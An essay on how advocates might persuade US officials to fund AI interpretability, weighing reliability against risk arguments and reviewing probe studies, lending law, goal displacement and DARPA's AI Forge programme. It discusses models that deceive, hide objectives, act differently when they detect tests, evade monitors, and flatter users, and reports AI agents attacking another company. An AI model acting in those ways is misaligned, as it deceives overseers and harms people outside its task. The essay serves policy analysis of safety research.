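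*From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) reported six more studies on subjects including health care, military spending and same-sex marriage. Left to themselves, people argued from their own moral values, even when trying to persuade someone who didn't share them. Arguments that appealed to the listener's values usually worked better. For example, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

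Feinberg and Willer's results support the general's version of the reliability argument more than the banker's. Many conservatives regard patriotism as a moral value, and the general draws on it by appealing to national strength, whereas the banker's appeal to lower error rates is practical and has no obvious moral value attached. The results also fit AE Studio's complaint that AI safety researchers didn't know how to talk to Republicans.

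The results may not carry over well to Congress. Participants in these experiments usually read only one message, whereas a senator hears from lobbyists who can make patriotic arguments for spending the money on something else. When every request for money invokes competition with China, doing so no longer makes a request stand out. On the other hand, Feinberg and Willer chose topics on which most Americans already had firm opinions. Few legislators have any opinion about interpretability, so a first impression may count for more.

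In *The Money or the Morals?*, Mayer and colleagues (2019) studied a setting closer to a government office, where employees try to get managers to act on social issues such as protecting the environment. They found that moral language worked better than economic language when employees tied it to the organisation's own values or mission, partly because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. Advocates commonly assume instead that managers respond best to arguments about profit.

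Managers resemble grant officers in some respects, since both control money and answer to an organisation. If the result transfers to grant officers, an advocate should match her argument to the agency's purpose. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote business, so the competitiveness argument may suit it. A defence agency exists to protect the country, so its staff might respond better to the risk argument, that an AI system could act against the people who rely on it, than to a promise of faster adoption.

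Deciding to spend a little of a company's money on recycling is different from the decision Congress makes. Programmes compete for research funding, and the people who defend the other programmes have had years to build support. None of these studies measured whether a frame would still win support against that competition.

### How the risk argument fared in 2026

By the middle of 2026, the administration was already treating advanced AI as a danger. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that an executive order on cybersecurity had created a voluntary programme in which the government could test new models for 30 days before release, with the intelligence agencies largely in charge. He said officials had also imposed worldwide export controls on the most advanced models with about 90 minutes' notice. Users of Anthropic's Fable model lost access to it in what Cognitive Revolution called the "Fable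 ban". Ball thought the government's reaction to Fable combined real concern about security, limited understanding of the technology and some politics.

These actions make it hard to argue that officials would respond only to talk of growth, since they responded forcefully to what the models could do. But they didn't fund interpretability on a large scale. Ball worried mainly that a small group of officials would test models the public had never heard of against standards that nobody could disclose. An advocate who persuades the government that AI is dangerous can't choose what it does next, and it may find secrecy and export controls quicker than research.

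In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calls to slow down followed, including the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Amodei that the heads of several rival companies supported. In March 2025, it would have been hard to imagine AI companies publicly uniting behind an argument about risk.

President Trump called the risk a hoax and refused to put "brakes" on AI. But the White House accord suggests that his administration would accept measures less burdensome than a slowdown, even if they were based on some of the same fears.

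Interpretability research is one of the less demanding remedies. A president who refuses to slow down still needs to keep AI systems under control, and an advocate can offer him research as a way to find problems without stopping development. She can do this while stating the risk in full. But Amodei wanted a slower pace partly to give interpretability time to catch up, so if she tells officials that research can replace a slowdown, she promises more than he thinks it can deliver.

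The attack also made the two arguments harder to separate. An AI agent that breaks into another company while carrying out an assigned task has failed its user, which makes it unreliable in the ordinary sense, and has also harmed people who never agreed to take part. In 2025 advocates had to choose between citing a familiar fault, such as an invented fact, and a hypothetical one, such as a deceptive plan. By autumn 2026 they could cite one real event that both a bank and a defence ministry would want to prevent.

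She has correspondingly less to lose by being open. In the earlier invented example, mentioning deceptive AI reduced the money an advocate could win from $40m to $30m. Openness then paid only if officials had a better than even chance of taking the danger seriously. Suppose that after the attack it costs her only $4m, so that she wins $36m. As before, half of the money goes to work on catastrophic risk if officials take the danger seriously, and 30% does if they don't. With a probability *p* that they do, she can expect, in millions of dollars,

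18*p* + 10.8(1 − *p*) = 10.8 + 7.2*p*

This is more than the $12m from talking only about reliability whenever *p* is above one sixth.

Openness will hurt advocates more in some offices than in others. An official whose president calls AI risk a hoax may find it dangerous to sign a grant that mentions extinction, whatever he believes himself. He could still sign one that mentions AI agents escaping human control, since the House Science Committee's staff described the aim of control research in almost those words in January. Advocates may still need to choose their words carefully for such an official, but they have much less reason than in 2025 to avoid the subject of AI risk.

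## Does interpretability make AI more reliable and more widely used?

Advocates can honestly make the reliability argument only if they have good reason to believe it. The argument combines two claims: that interpretability research makes AI more dependable, and that organisations would use AI more if people understood it better. Engineers have tested the first claim on practical tasks, with mixed results. Advocates usually support the second with a few examples, the best known being the mortgage lender.

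Both claims depend on how interpretability compares with the alternatives. *Black-box* methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. A company that wants to stop leaks of personal data could read a model's activations, but it could also have a second model check every message or train an ordinary classifier on the text. Interpretability improves reliability only if it works better than these methods or does the same job for less money.

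### A disappointing test at Google DeepMind

By 2025 interpretability researchers had put much of their effort into *sparse autoencoders*, networks that turn a model's activity into features. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so it was hard to tell how well the autoencoders worked. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing them on a task with a purpose other than interpretability.

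The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, even when the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak. The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on nearly 4,000 more, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test requests looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The researchers expected the features to help because a detector that used a handful of meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

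They found instead that an ordinary linear probe, the simplest kind, scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that used a single feature could not even fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

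Part of the problem was that autoencoders discard information. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity performed worse than one trained on the activity itself, by about 0.002 on familiar requests and about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, where a detector most needs to be dependable.

The features did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe trained on those examples might have learned to classify any question as harmless. The researchers corrected the data before they trained the linear probe, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

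That credit may be small, though. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could expose such accidental patterns about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were fooled by promising results for autoencoders that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a good alternative.

The linear probe that performed best also reads the model's internal activity, so these results don't show that looking inside a model is useless. But the researchers learned very little from the probe about how the model works, and they mostly didn't need that understanding for the probe to be useful. This is a problem for advocates who have told ministers that reliable AI requires understanding AI.

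### Rakuten's probes and the price of checking everything

Goodfire got a better result from autoencoders than DeepMind did when it built Rakuten's detector of personal data. Probes that used autoencoder features generalized better from synthetic training messages to real ones than ordinary probes did. They also did better in Japanese, though not in tests that used only English. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from DeepMind's result: the change from training data to real data may have been larger, the detector judged single words instead of whole messages, and the underlying model was not designed for Japanese. If so, features may be most useful when a company has poor training data, which is a common problem.

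Probes compare less favourably with black-box methods than Goodfire's headline figures suggest, because larger models did about as well as the probe when Goodfire prompted them to find personal data. GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much as the probe, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire also says that some customers should choose an ordinary classifier, like the one that rivalled its probe. It argues for probes on the grounds that a company can add a new one, say for medical details, at almost no extra running cost and without affecting its existing ones. Retraining a classifier to detect something new can make it worse at what it already does.

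Kramár and colleagues give a fuller comparison in their work on cyberattack requests to Gemini. They compare their best-tested probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to judge each request.

| | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
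| Missed: short, direct attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks buried in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks that an AI rewrote as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

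The simple probe failed almost completely on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If an attacker puts a 100-token request into a 900,000-token prompt full of innocent code, the request contributes about 0.01% of the average. The probe Google selected computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so innocent code elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower the score. Training an earlier kind of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

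The overall error rates look low partly because the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a product with very many honest users, but it means that a probe with an overall error of 2.6% can miss more than 40% of the attacks in one category.

The black-box judge was slightly more accurate overall, although the margins of error are wide. The probe's main advantage is price. Even combining it with a language model that handled the doubtful cases cost only about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Google could therefore have recognised attacks without interpretability, but it needed a method cheap enough to run on every request.

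Google's probes screen what users ask, and Rakuten's remove personal data from what customers write. An official might reasonably call this an improvement in reliability, but neither makes the main model's answers more accurate. Detectors of invented facts, like those in *Features as Rewards*, come closer to what a bank or hospital means by reliability.

### Improving the model itself

Potts thinks sceptics underrate how often analysis has led to better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see what the parts of an image classifier responded to, and used it to find a design that beat every other on a standard test. The discovery of *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, helped researchers design better alternatives to the usual architecture. Studying how models keep track of word order helped researchers make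 models that handle much longer documents.

These examples show that understanding models is useful, but they are mostly about making models more capable. Potts also defines interpretability broadly, to include informal analysis guided by intuition and trial and error. By that definition, almost any engineer who investigates why a model fails is doing interpretability, and it would be surprising if this had never helped. An advocate who wants funding for research into circuits can't cite all of that success as evidence for it.

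Potts's counterexample is closer to what customers complain about. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit, and no monitor of the model's internals gave a warning. Potts writes that he would have been convinced interpretability was going to work for safety if it had played a meaningful part. The episode also gives reason to doubt promises that interpretability will make products dependable.

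### Does opacity keep organisations from using AI?

Even if interpretability makes AI more reliable, it will increase adoption only if organisations are holding back because AI is unreliable or opaque.

Opacity has not stopped people from using AI in general. VentureBeat attributes the "exceptional market adoption" of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to their ability to solve practical problems. Users could not see how these models worked, and most did not ask to. So the argument that interpretability would make AI more widely used has to be about the tasks for which organisations still refuse to use it.

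Amodei makes this narrower claim about high-stakes jobs. It is plausible, but it combines the need to limit errors with one proposed way of doing so. A bank that wants to limit its losses could wait for interpretability researchers to work out how bad the errors might get. It could also test the system on a hundred thousand old cases, cap the size of the transactions the system handles, or have a person approve anything unusual. Amodei gives no evidence that banks have tried these methods and found them inadequate.

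Asking companies why they don't use AI would help, but only if the questions were specific. An executive who says she doesn't trust AI might mean that it makes too many mistakes, that nobody has measured how many it makes, that a regulator might ask for an explanation, or that she wouldn't know whom to hold liable. Better testing would address the first two concerns at least as directly as interpretability would, and a contract might address the last.

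Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who has written widely on exaggerated claims about AI, made a similar point to VentureBeat in 2025. He thinks interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many of the best safety techniques, such as filtering a model's answers before a user sees them, don't require looking inside the model. He warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system whose inner workings they don't fully understand. He judges a system by whether it works reliably under real conditions.

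Most technologies support Kapoor's view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. If a business can observe the result it cares about, a good track record will usually persuade it sooner than a good explanation of how the technology works.

### What a lender must tell a refused borrower

The law might still require an explanation even when customers don't. Amodei gives the example of mortgages, where he calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" to adoption. American law does require lenders to give reasons, but these differ in kind from the explanations that interpretability researchers are trying to produce.

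The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, publishes an official interpretation that sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages giving more than four. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from America's Credit Unions, quotes the limits on what they can say. A lender can't just cite internal policy or tell the applicant that her score was too low, but it "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

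A lender can often find the main reasons for refusing a loan without looking inside its model. Suppose an applicant scores 600 and needs 620. The lender changes one fact about her at a time to match a typical successful applicant, then runs the model again. With typical debts she scores 630, with a typical length of employment 608, and with a typical income 605. The lender can therefore tell her that her debts were the main reason for the refusal.

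The method has weaknesses. Two facts may matter only in combination, so changing either alone has little effect. A language model that reads bank statements and emails doesn't work from a list of separate facts, and small changes in wording might alter its answer. Such a model could write an explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation would match the calculation. Interpretability could help lenders, for instance by showing that a model had inferred an applicant's race from her address even though its explanation cited her debts.

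Interpretability would have to become far more dependable before lenders could use it to explain their refusals. A lender must give reasons to every applicant it refuses, but in 2025 circuit tracing worked on only a minority of prompts. To meet that requirement, somebody would also have to translate the list of active features into a reason that the applicant could recognise.

The government has also changed its position on complex models. In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even when they relied on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular behind that announcement on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), a few weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. The withdrawal removed the agency's advice about algorithms but not the duty to give reasons. The regulation still includes a sample refusal letter with a space for "Principal Reason(s)",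 according to a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules and last checked this one for updates in August 2026.

So the law makes some opaque models hard to use for lending, but it doesn't ban them for being opaque. An advocate could fairly say that interpretability might one day help lenders check the reasons they give for their decisions. It would be false to say that the law keeps AI out of mortgage lending until researchers can explain how it works internally, and a senator's lawyer could easily point out the error.

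### Whether interpretability could catch a deceptive model

The same technical limits affect both the reliability argument and the risk argument, so an advocate can't avoid them by falling back on the risk argument if interpretability has done only a modest amount for reliability. Some of the researchers who know these limits best doubt that interpretability will ever reliably find deceptive AI.

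Neel Nanda worked on both Google studies above and is a founder of mechanistic interpretability. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, he now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda used to accept the usual argument for interpretability, that a model can fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. He now thinks people who make this argument hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

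Nanda's reasons are mostly about what researchers might miss. Their tools explain only part of what a model does and introduce errors. A model also seems to contain many special cases and half-learned habits alongside its tidier mechanisms. To rule out a deceptive plan, researchers would have to explain enough of the model, and nobody knows whether that means 90% or 99.99%. A clever model might also learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools couldn't read them. Nanda is more hopeful about proving that a model *is* deceptive, since one clear example would be enough.

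He doesn't conclude that people should stop the research. He wants several imperfect safeguards, with interpretability as one of them, because it may catch things that the others miss. Suppose that a set of behavioural tests misses 20% of deceptive models and that an interpretability tool, used alone, misses half. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

That would halve the danger, even though the tool is much worse than the tests. But the tool adds nothing if it catches only models that the tests would have caught. And 10% is still far from safe. To get below 0.1%, developers would need eight such tools with independent mistakes, which is hard to imagine when they all read the same activations.

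Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a harsher criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that researchers who try to explain a model through its neurons and circuits misunderstand complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. The numbers that make up an advanced model fill terabytes, but researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, nobody would have needed such a big model. A shorter explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which account for much of the danger.

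Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed, and they call the returns on a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but the highlighting hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the large model Chinchilla did a single task, but the parts the team identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

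Their argument about length is weaker than their historical account. It shows that nobody will write a short and complete account of a large model, but a safety inspector doesn't need one to check whether the model is lying, just as a doctor can test for one disease without describing the whole patient. Potts also thinks it is too early to give up. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so in his view they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a model might deceive people only in those cases.

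Hendrycks and Hiscott also support studying models' insides. They recommend *representation engineering*, a method of finding patterns of activity spread across many neurons and strengthening or weakening them. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to jailbreak, though Hendrycks works on this method and so has a stake in the comparison. Their criticism, like DeepMind's results, counts mainly against research that tries to explain everything from the bottom up, so an agency could take it seriously and still fund interpretability.

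Amodei's essay offers some encouraging evidence that interpretability can help find hidden flaws. In an experiment at Anthropic, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to a real investigation, though the successful teams might have found the problem without them. The teams also had the great advantage of knowing that there was a problem to find. Someone inspecting a new model doesn't know that, and also has to avoid flagging models that have no hidden flaw.

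### Why weak tools can still be worth more against deception

On this evidence, interpretability is further from catching deceptive models than from filtering out personal data. It might still be more valuable for catching deception, because the alternatives there are much worse.

A company can measure ordinary errors by testing. If a system makes no serious mistakes in *n* tests that resemble its real work, the company can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about

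3 / *n*

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one in a thousand, and with three million it is one in a million. Running that many tests may be expensive, but the company doesn't need to understand anything about the model to do it.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the tests as it will in use. Aspirin works the same way inside a clinical trial as outside it, but models can already sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, three million clean results are almost no evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Developers have other black-box methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning or setting traps for it, and Nanda thinks that some of these are more promising than interpretability for the first really powerful systems. But these methods also depend on the model not noticing them. Even a crude signal from the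 model's internals could add evidence that no amount of ordinary testing would provide. Researchers might also use interpretability to stop a model from recognising tests, which would make the black-box methods more trustworthy.

So the technical doubts weaken both arguments, but they weaken the reliability argument more. An official who hears only about reliability can fairly ask why the government shouldn't spend the money on better testing. The advocate has no very good answer for most commercial faults, though she does have one for deception.

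This also limits what she can say about reliability. She can say that methods that read a model's internal activity already let companies screen requests cheaply, and that more research may help them find faults that testing misses. She can also express the hope that this might make AI usable for some high-stakes work. The evidence doesn't support telling a senator that AI will stay unreliable until researchers understand its circuits, or that companies are waiting for them to do so.

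## Does the research drift towards product debugging?

Interpretability already works well enough to filter personal data out of customers' messages, but nobody knows whether it will ever reliably catch a deceptive model. An official who has to show results therefore has good reason to fund filters. If advocates raise money by promising reliability, the field could gradually turn to product debugging, even though many of its researchers joined because they worried about deception.

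### How organisations lose sight of their goals

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A large organisation needs its staff to follow rules, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In time the staff come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even in situations the rule-makers never imagined. Merton called this a displacement of goals, because a means has become an end.

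One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, and officials turned him down because he had left the country to join Byrd's American expedition. The rule was presumably meant to test whether an applicant was attached to the United States, but officials used it to exclude a man who had just explored Antarctica on the country's behalf.

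Warner and Havens argued in *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968) that vague goals are especially vulnerable to displacement. People who can't tell what would count as achieving a goal still have to make plans and justify their budgets, so they turn to something they can measure. For example, a church that wants to deepen its members' faith may end up working to raise attendance.

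Detecting deceptive AI is a vague goal because progress towards it is hard to measure. Nobody knows how many deceptive models there are, so nobody can say what share of them a tool would catch. Progress is easier to measure for a team that wants a chatbot to invent fewer facts, because it can count the invented facts before and after its work.

Merton's theory doesn't fit every case, though, because it describes organisations that lose an aim they once had. An agency that has heard only about reliability never aimed to catch deceptive AI. If it pays for better chatbots, it has done what it set out to do, even though the advocate and the researchers she wanted to support have lost out.

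### From a budget line to a research field

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an advocate persuades Congress to give an agency $20m a year for interpretability because it will make American AI more reliable. The research could then drift in five steps:

1. **Stated purpose.** Congress describes the money as funding for "reliable AI". The advocate privately cares most about deception, but she didn't mention it, so the law doesn't either.
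2. **Call for proposals.** A programme manager who never met the advocate has to turn this purpose into research topics. She asks for ways to reduce failures in systems that people already use, which is what "reliable" means to her.
3. **Success measure.** Her superiors want to know what the money achieved, so she decides to count failures before and after each project.
4. **Choice of projects.** Reviewers compare the proposals by that measure. A team that works on invented facts can promise a 10% reduction. A team that looks for hidden objectives can't promise any number, so it loses or rewrites its proposal to be about invented facts.
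5. **Hiring.** The winning teams recruit students and engineers who are good at fixing product faults. Some of these people later review other teams' proposals.

Everyone in this story acts sensibly and in good faith. The hiring is probably the hardest part to reverse, because a later programme manager who wanted to fund work on deception would find fewer people able to do it. Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* includes a guess that fewer than 150 people in the world worked full time on interpretability. If each researcher costs $150,000 a year, also an invented figure, $20m would pay for about 130 of them. A single modest programme could therefore change what most of the field works on.

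### A common fault and a hidden objective

The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In another example with invented figures, a chatbot answers a billion queries a year and makes the same kind of mistake in 1% of them. Each mistake costs someone $1, so the total loss is $10m a year. A debugging team cuts the mistakes by a tenth, which saves $1m a year.

A second team studies whether the model has a hidden objective, an aim that it acquired in training and conceals. There is a 1% chance each year that such an objective will cause a loss of $100bn, so the expected loss is $1bn a year. The team reduces that chance only to 0.99%, which saves an average of $10m a year.

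| | Common fault | Hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss each year | $10m | $1bn |
| Reduction | One tenth | One hundredth |
| Value of the reduction each year | $1m | $10m |
| Failures prevented in an average year | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

The work on the hidden objective is worth ten times as much as the debugging, but it prevents one disaster every 10,000 years on average. A funder who counts observed failures will therefore see a million fewer mistakes from the debugging team and almost certainly no change from the team working on the hidden objective.

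However, the funder has reason to be cautious about the 1% chance of disaster, because it is a guess and a team that wants money has an incentive to guess high. If the true chance is 0.1% a year, the two projects are worth the same, and if it is lower, the debugging is worth more. A funder that accepted such estimates without question would soon favor the teams that imagined the largest disasters.

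The second team would have a better measure if researchers planted hidden objectives in 100 models and counted how many a new tool finds, as Anthropic's red and blue teams did on a small scale. If the tool finds 30 and ordinary testing finds 20, a programme manager can show her superiors the improvement. The result would mean less if planted objectives were easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, but it would still be closer to the real aim than a count of customers' complaints.

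### AI Forge so far

AI Forge is the best test of how money raised with the reliability argument is spent. It carries out a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, where the White House justified interpretability by its military uses and left out deceptive models. If that justification removed deception from the research agenda, the effect should be visible in AI Forge.

DARPA prepared the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI. In January 2026 it held a workshop for eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials, who agreed on the most important problems. It also consulted people who had written the AI Action Plan. The resulting roadmap, *AI Forge*, sets fifteen research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working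 under deliberate attack. DARPA intends to update the challenges every six months.

The launch followed on 1 June. In the announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge said that AI companies have the models and computing power while universities do deep research and train people, and that neither can easily do this work alone. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF said the programme would link both to "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community".

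DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from the same day, describes projects that cost from $750,000 to $3m or more and last up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards annually. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives a first-round limit of $1.5m, excluding computing costs. According to the same page, each university may submit one proposal per round, on a single challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the programme, passes the proposals to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who later demonstrate their results to it.

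Universities were keen to take part, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request. By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* had announced that the first round was closed, but GovSignals still listed no active projects or published results. DARPA's own programme page named no winners in late October.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints a release from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The release gives a $40m budget for AI Forge as part of an agreement with NSF, but doesn't specify the period it covers. At $1.5m each, that would pay for at most 26 projects across all three subjects. If the agencies divided the money equally among them, interpretability would get eight or nine projects.

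AI Forge has a stated purpose, a call for proposals and some indication of how it will measure success. Until the council announces its choices, nobody can tell what kind of research it prefers or whom the winning teams will hire.

### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA wants to move from explaining AI in routine settings to "operational interpretability", which would help military and intelligence staff understand a system's reasoning, anticipate its failures and oversee it. The table sorts the five challenges by the purpose each would mainly serve, which is a matter of judgement because most could serve more than one.

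| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Tests of which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and how they behave under stress | Military use, with some debugging |
| Long-horizon failures | Ways to find out, without access to a model's internals, why a system failed after many steps | Debugging |
| Automated interpretability | Automatic explanations for different kinds of user, with checks that they are true | Military use |
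| Interpretability of agents | Ways to trace an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and memory | Debugging and detecting deception |
| AI for scientific discovery | Ways to judge AI-generated science when the AI knows more than the experts | None of these directly |

The work on causes could help safety researchers a good deal. Most current methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision, and DARPA wants to know whether the feature caused it. Someone investigating a suspicious model would want to know the same thing. But DARPA's stated reasons are accountability and debugging when a system doesn't perform as expected, and it never mentions a model that hides its aims.

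The challenge on long-horizon failures is the closest to ordinary debugging. When a system fails after hours of work, the operator wants to know whether the cause was an early mistake, a misleading input or a gradual change in behaviour. DARPA asks for methods that work from the outside, so a winning project might not involve interpretability in the narrower sense of studying a model's internal computations.

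DARPA recognises that an automated system that explains a model's decisions in fluent prose might make the explanations up, and that operators might then trust the model too much. It therefore asks for continuous checks so that helpful explanations don't become "a vector for deception". A safety advocate would want those checks too, though a badly built explainer could deceive operators without having any aims of its own.

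Interpretability of agents is most useful to someone worried about deceptive AI, because it covers how an agent forms its goals. A tool that could reveal those goals would be very close to what safety advocates want. However, DARPA describes investigations that begin when a monitor detects a deviation from intended behaviour, and an agent that deceived people successfully might never trigger the monitor.

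The challenge on scientific discovery is partly about how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and DARPA uses the term too. Success would help people judge a superhuman system's work, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the system's goals.

DARPA chose the five challenges partly because they "lack immediate commercial payoff" and private industry neglects them, and none is about keeping a company's customers happy. This suggests that any drift at AI Forge would be towards what military operators need rather than product debugging. However, none of the challenges is mainly about detecting a model that conceals its objectives.

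### Misalignment under the heading of control

Deception is much more prominent in the rest of the roadmap. DARPA treats misalignment as a problem in its own right in three of the five challenges on AI control:

- **Steering models.** DARPA writes that many AI failures are "failures of intent" and not ordinary software bugs. The training may have rewarded the wrong thing, or a model that did well in training may go badly wrong in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask people for guidance.
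- **Containing agents.** Researchers would build secure environments for agents on the assumption that the agents can't be trusted, because their learned goals may differ from what the operator wants. DARPA mentions an AI scientist that exhibits "rogue behavior" as a case such an environment should handle.
- **Predicting behaviour.** DARPA acknowledges that a capable agent may learn to recognise a test and exploit it. It asks for tests that "probe for deception and goal drift", and for estimates of the risk of rare catastrophic failures as well as average performance.

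The last of these is strong evidence against simple displacement. The funder in the invented example ignored hidden objectives because it counted only failures that had already happened. DARPA explicitly asks for estimates of failures too rare to show up in such a count. Its robustness challenges also ask for ways to detect and withstand hidden backdoors, a problem that IFP had urged the government in 2025 to work on.

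DARPA doesn't say who put misalignment on the list. AI companies that employ safety researchers may have raised it at the workshop, or DARPA's staff may have thought of it. So we can't infer that the reliability argument would have led to misalignment being listed without help from someone who already understood the risk.

The way DARPA organised the subjects could still reduce the role of interpretability. Each university has to pick one challenge per round. A team that picks the one on probing for deception may decide that behavioural tests are more likely to produce a result within a year than new methods for reading a model's internals. That would be good for research on catastrophic risk but bad for anyone who had raised the money specifically for interpretability.

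DARPA also judges misalignment from the operator's point of view. It defines control as making AI systems "reliably execute human intent", and the intent is that of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its roadmap begins with integrating AI into "warfighting functions", including systems that act too fast for traditional human oversight. DARPA also hopes the research will speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. An advocate who fears that armies will give AI too much authority might end up helping to fund tools that make commanders more willing to do so.

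Continual learning lets a system keep changing after deployment, which gives an enemy more chances to corrupt it. DARPA's roadmap "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", so researchers are expected to make the practice safer rather than ask whether the armed forces should avoid it. In its challenges on control, DARPA repeatedly asks for safeguards that don't reduce a mission's effectiveness. Researchers can do useful safety work under these conditions, but a project that concluded that a system was too dangerous to deploy would be awkward for its funders.

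### How AI Forge will measure success and choose people

DARPA says that teams must test interpretability methods on "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks". If these measure how quickly an operator can explain a navigation error, teams will build tools for that. Including models with planted objectives would give teams a reason to search for hidden aims.

The Department of War has raised a concern much like Warner and Havens's. In the release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, it promises to rely less on "narrow activity metrics" when it assesses its laboratories, because these can encourage an organisation to report volume instead of results. But the new system covers only the department's own laboratories and certain research centres attached to it, and the release doesn't extend it to the university projects in AI Forge. A focus on results also wouldn't fully solve the problem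 for catastrophic risk, since an auditor can't easily verify that a disaster would have happened without the research.

The eligibility rules may also influence the research. Only American universities and military academies can apply, so an independent safety laboratory could take part only as a university's partner. Project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents, and GovSignals says that other foreign researchers need approval to join at the pitch stage. In its June request, DARPA asked universities about their partnerships with defence companies and their record of turning research into working technology. It was compiling a list of interested universities then, and the answers may not affect awards, but if they do, they will favour people used to solving problems for the armed forces.

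By the programme's rules, winning teams should normally release their work under a permissive open-source licence. This helps safety advocates, because a researcher who wants to study deception could then use and modify any software the programme pays for, whatever its original purpose.

### Safety researchers who chose measurable tasks

Some researchers, like funders, prefer measurable work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models because it was disappointed with how little such work had achieved, including its own tests of sparse autoencoders. The team now starts with a problem that matters for making very advanced AI go well, then picks a *proxy task*, a smaller task that gives measurable evidence of progress.

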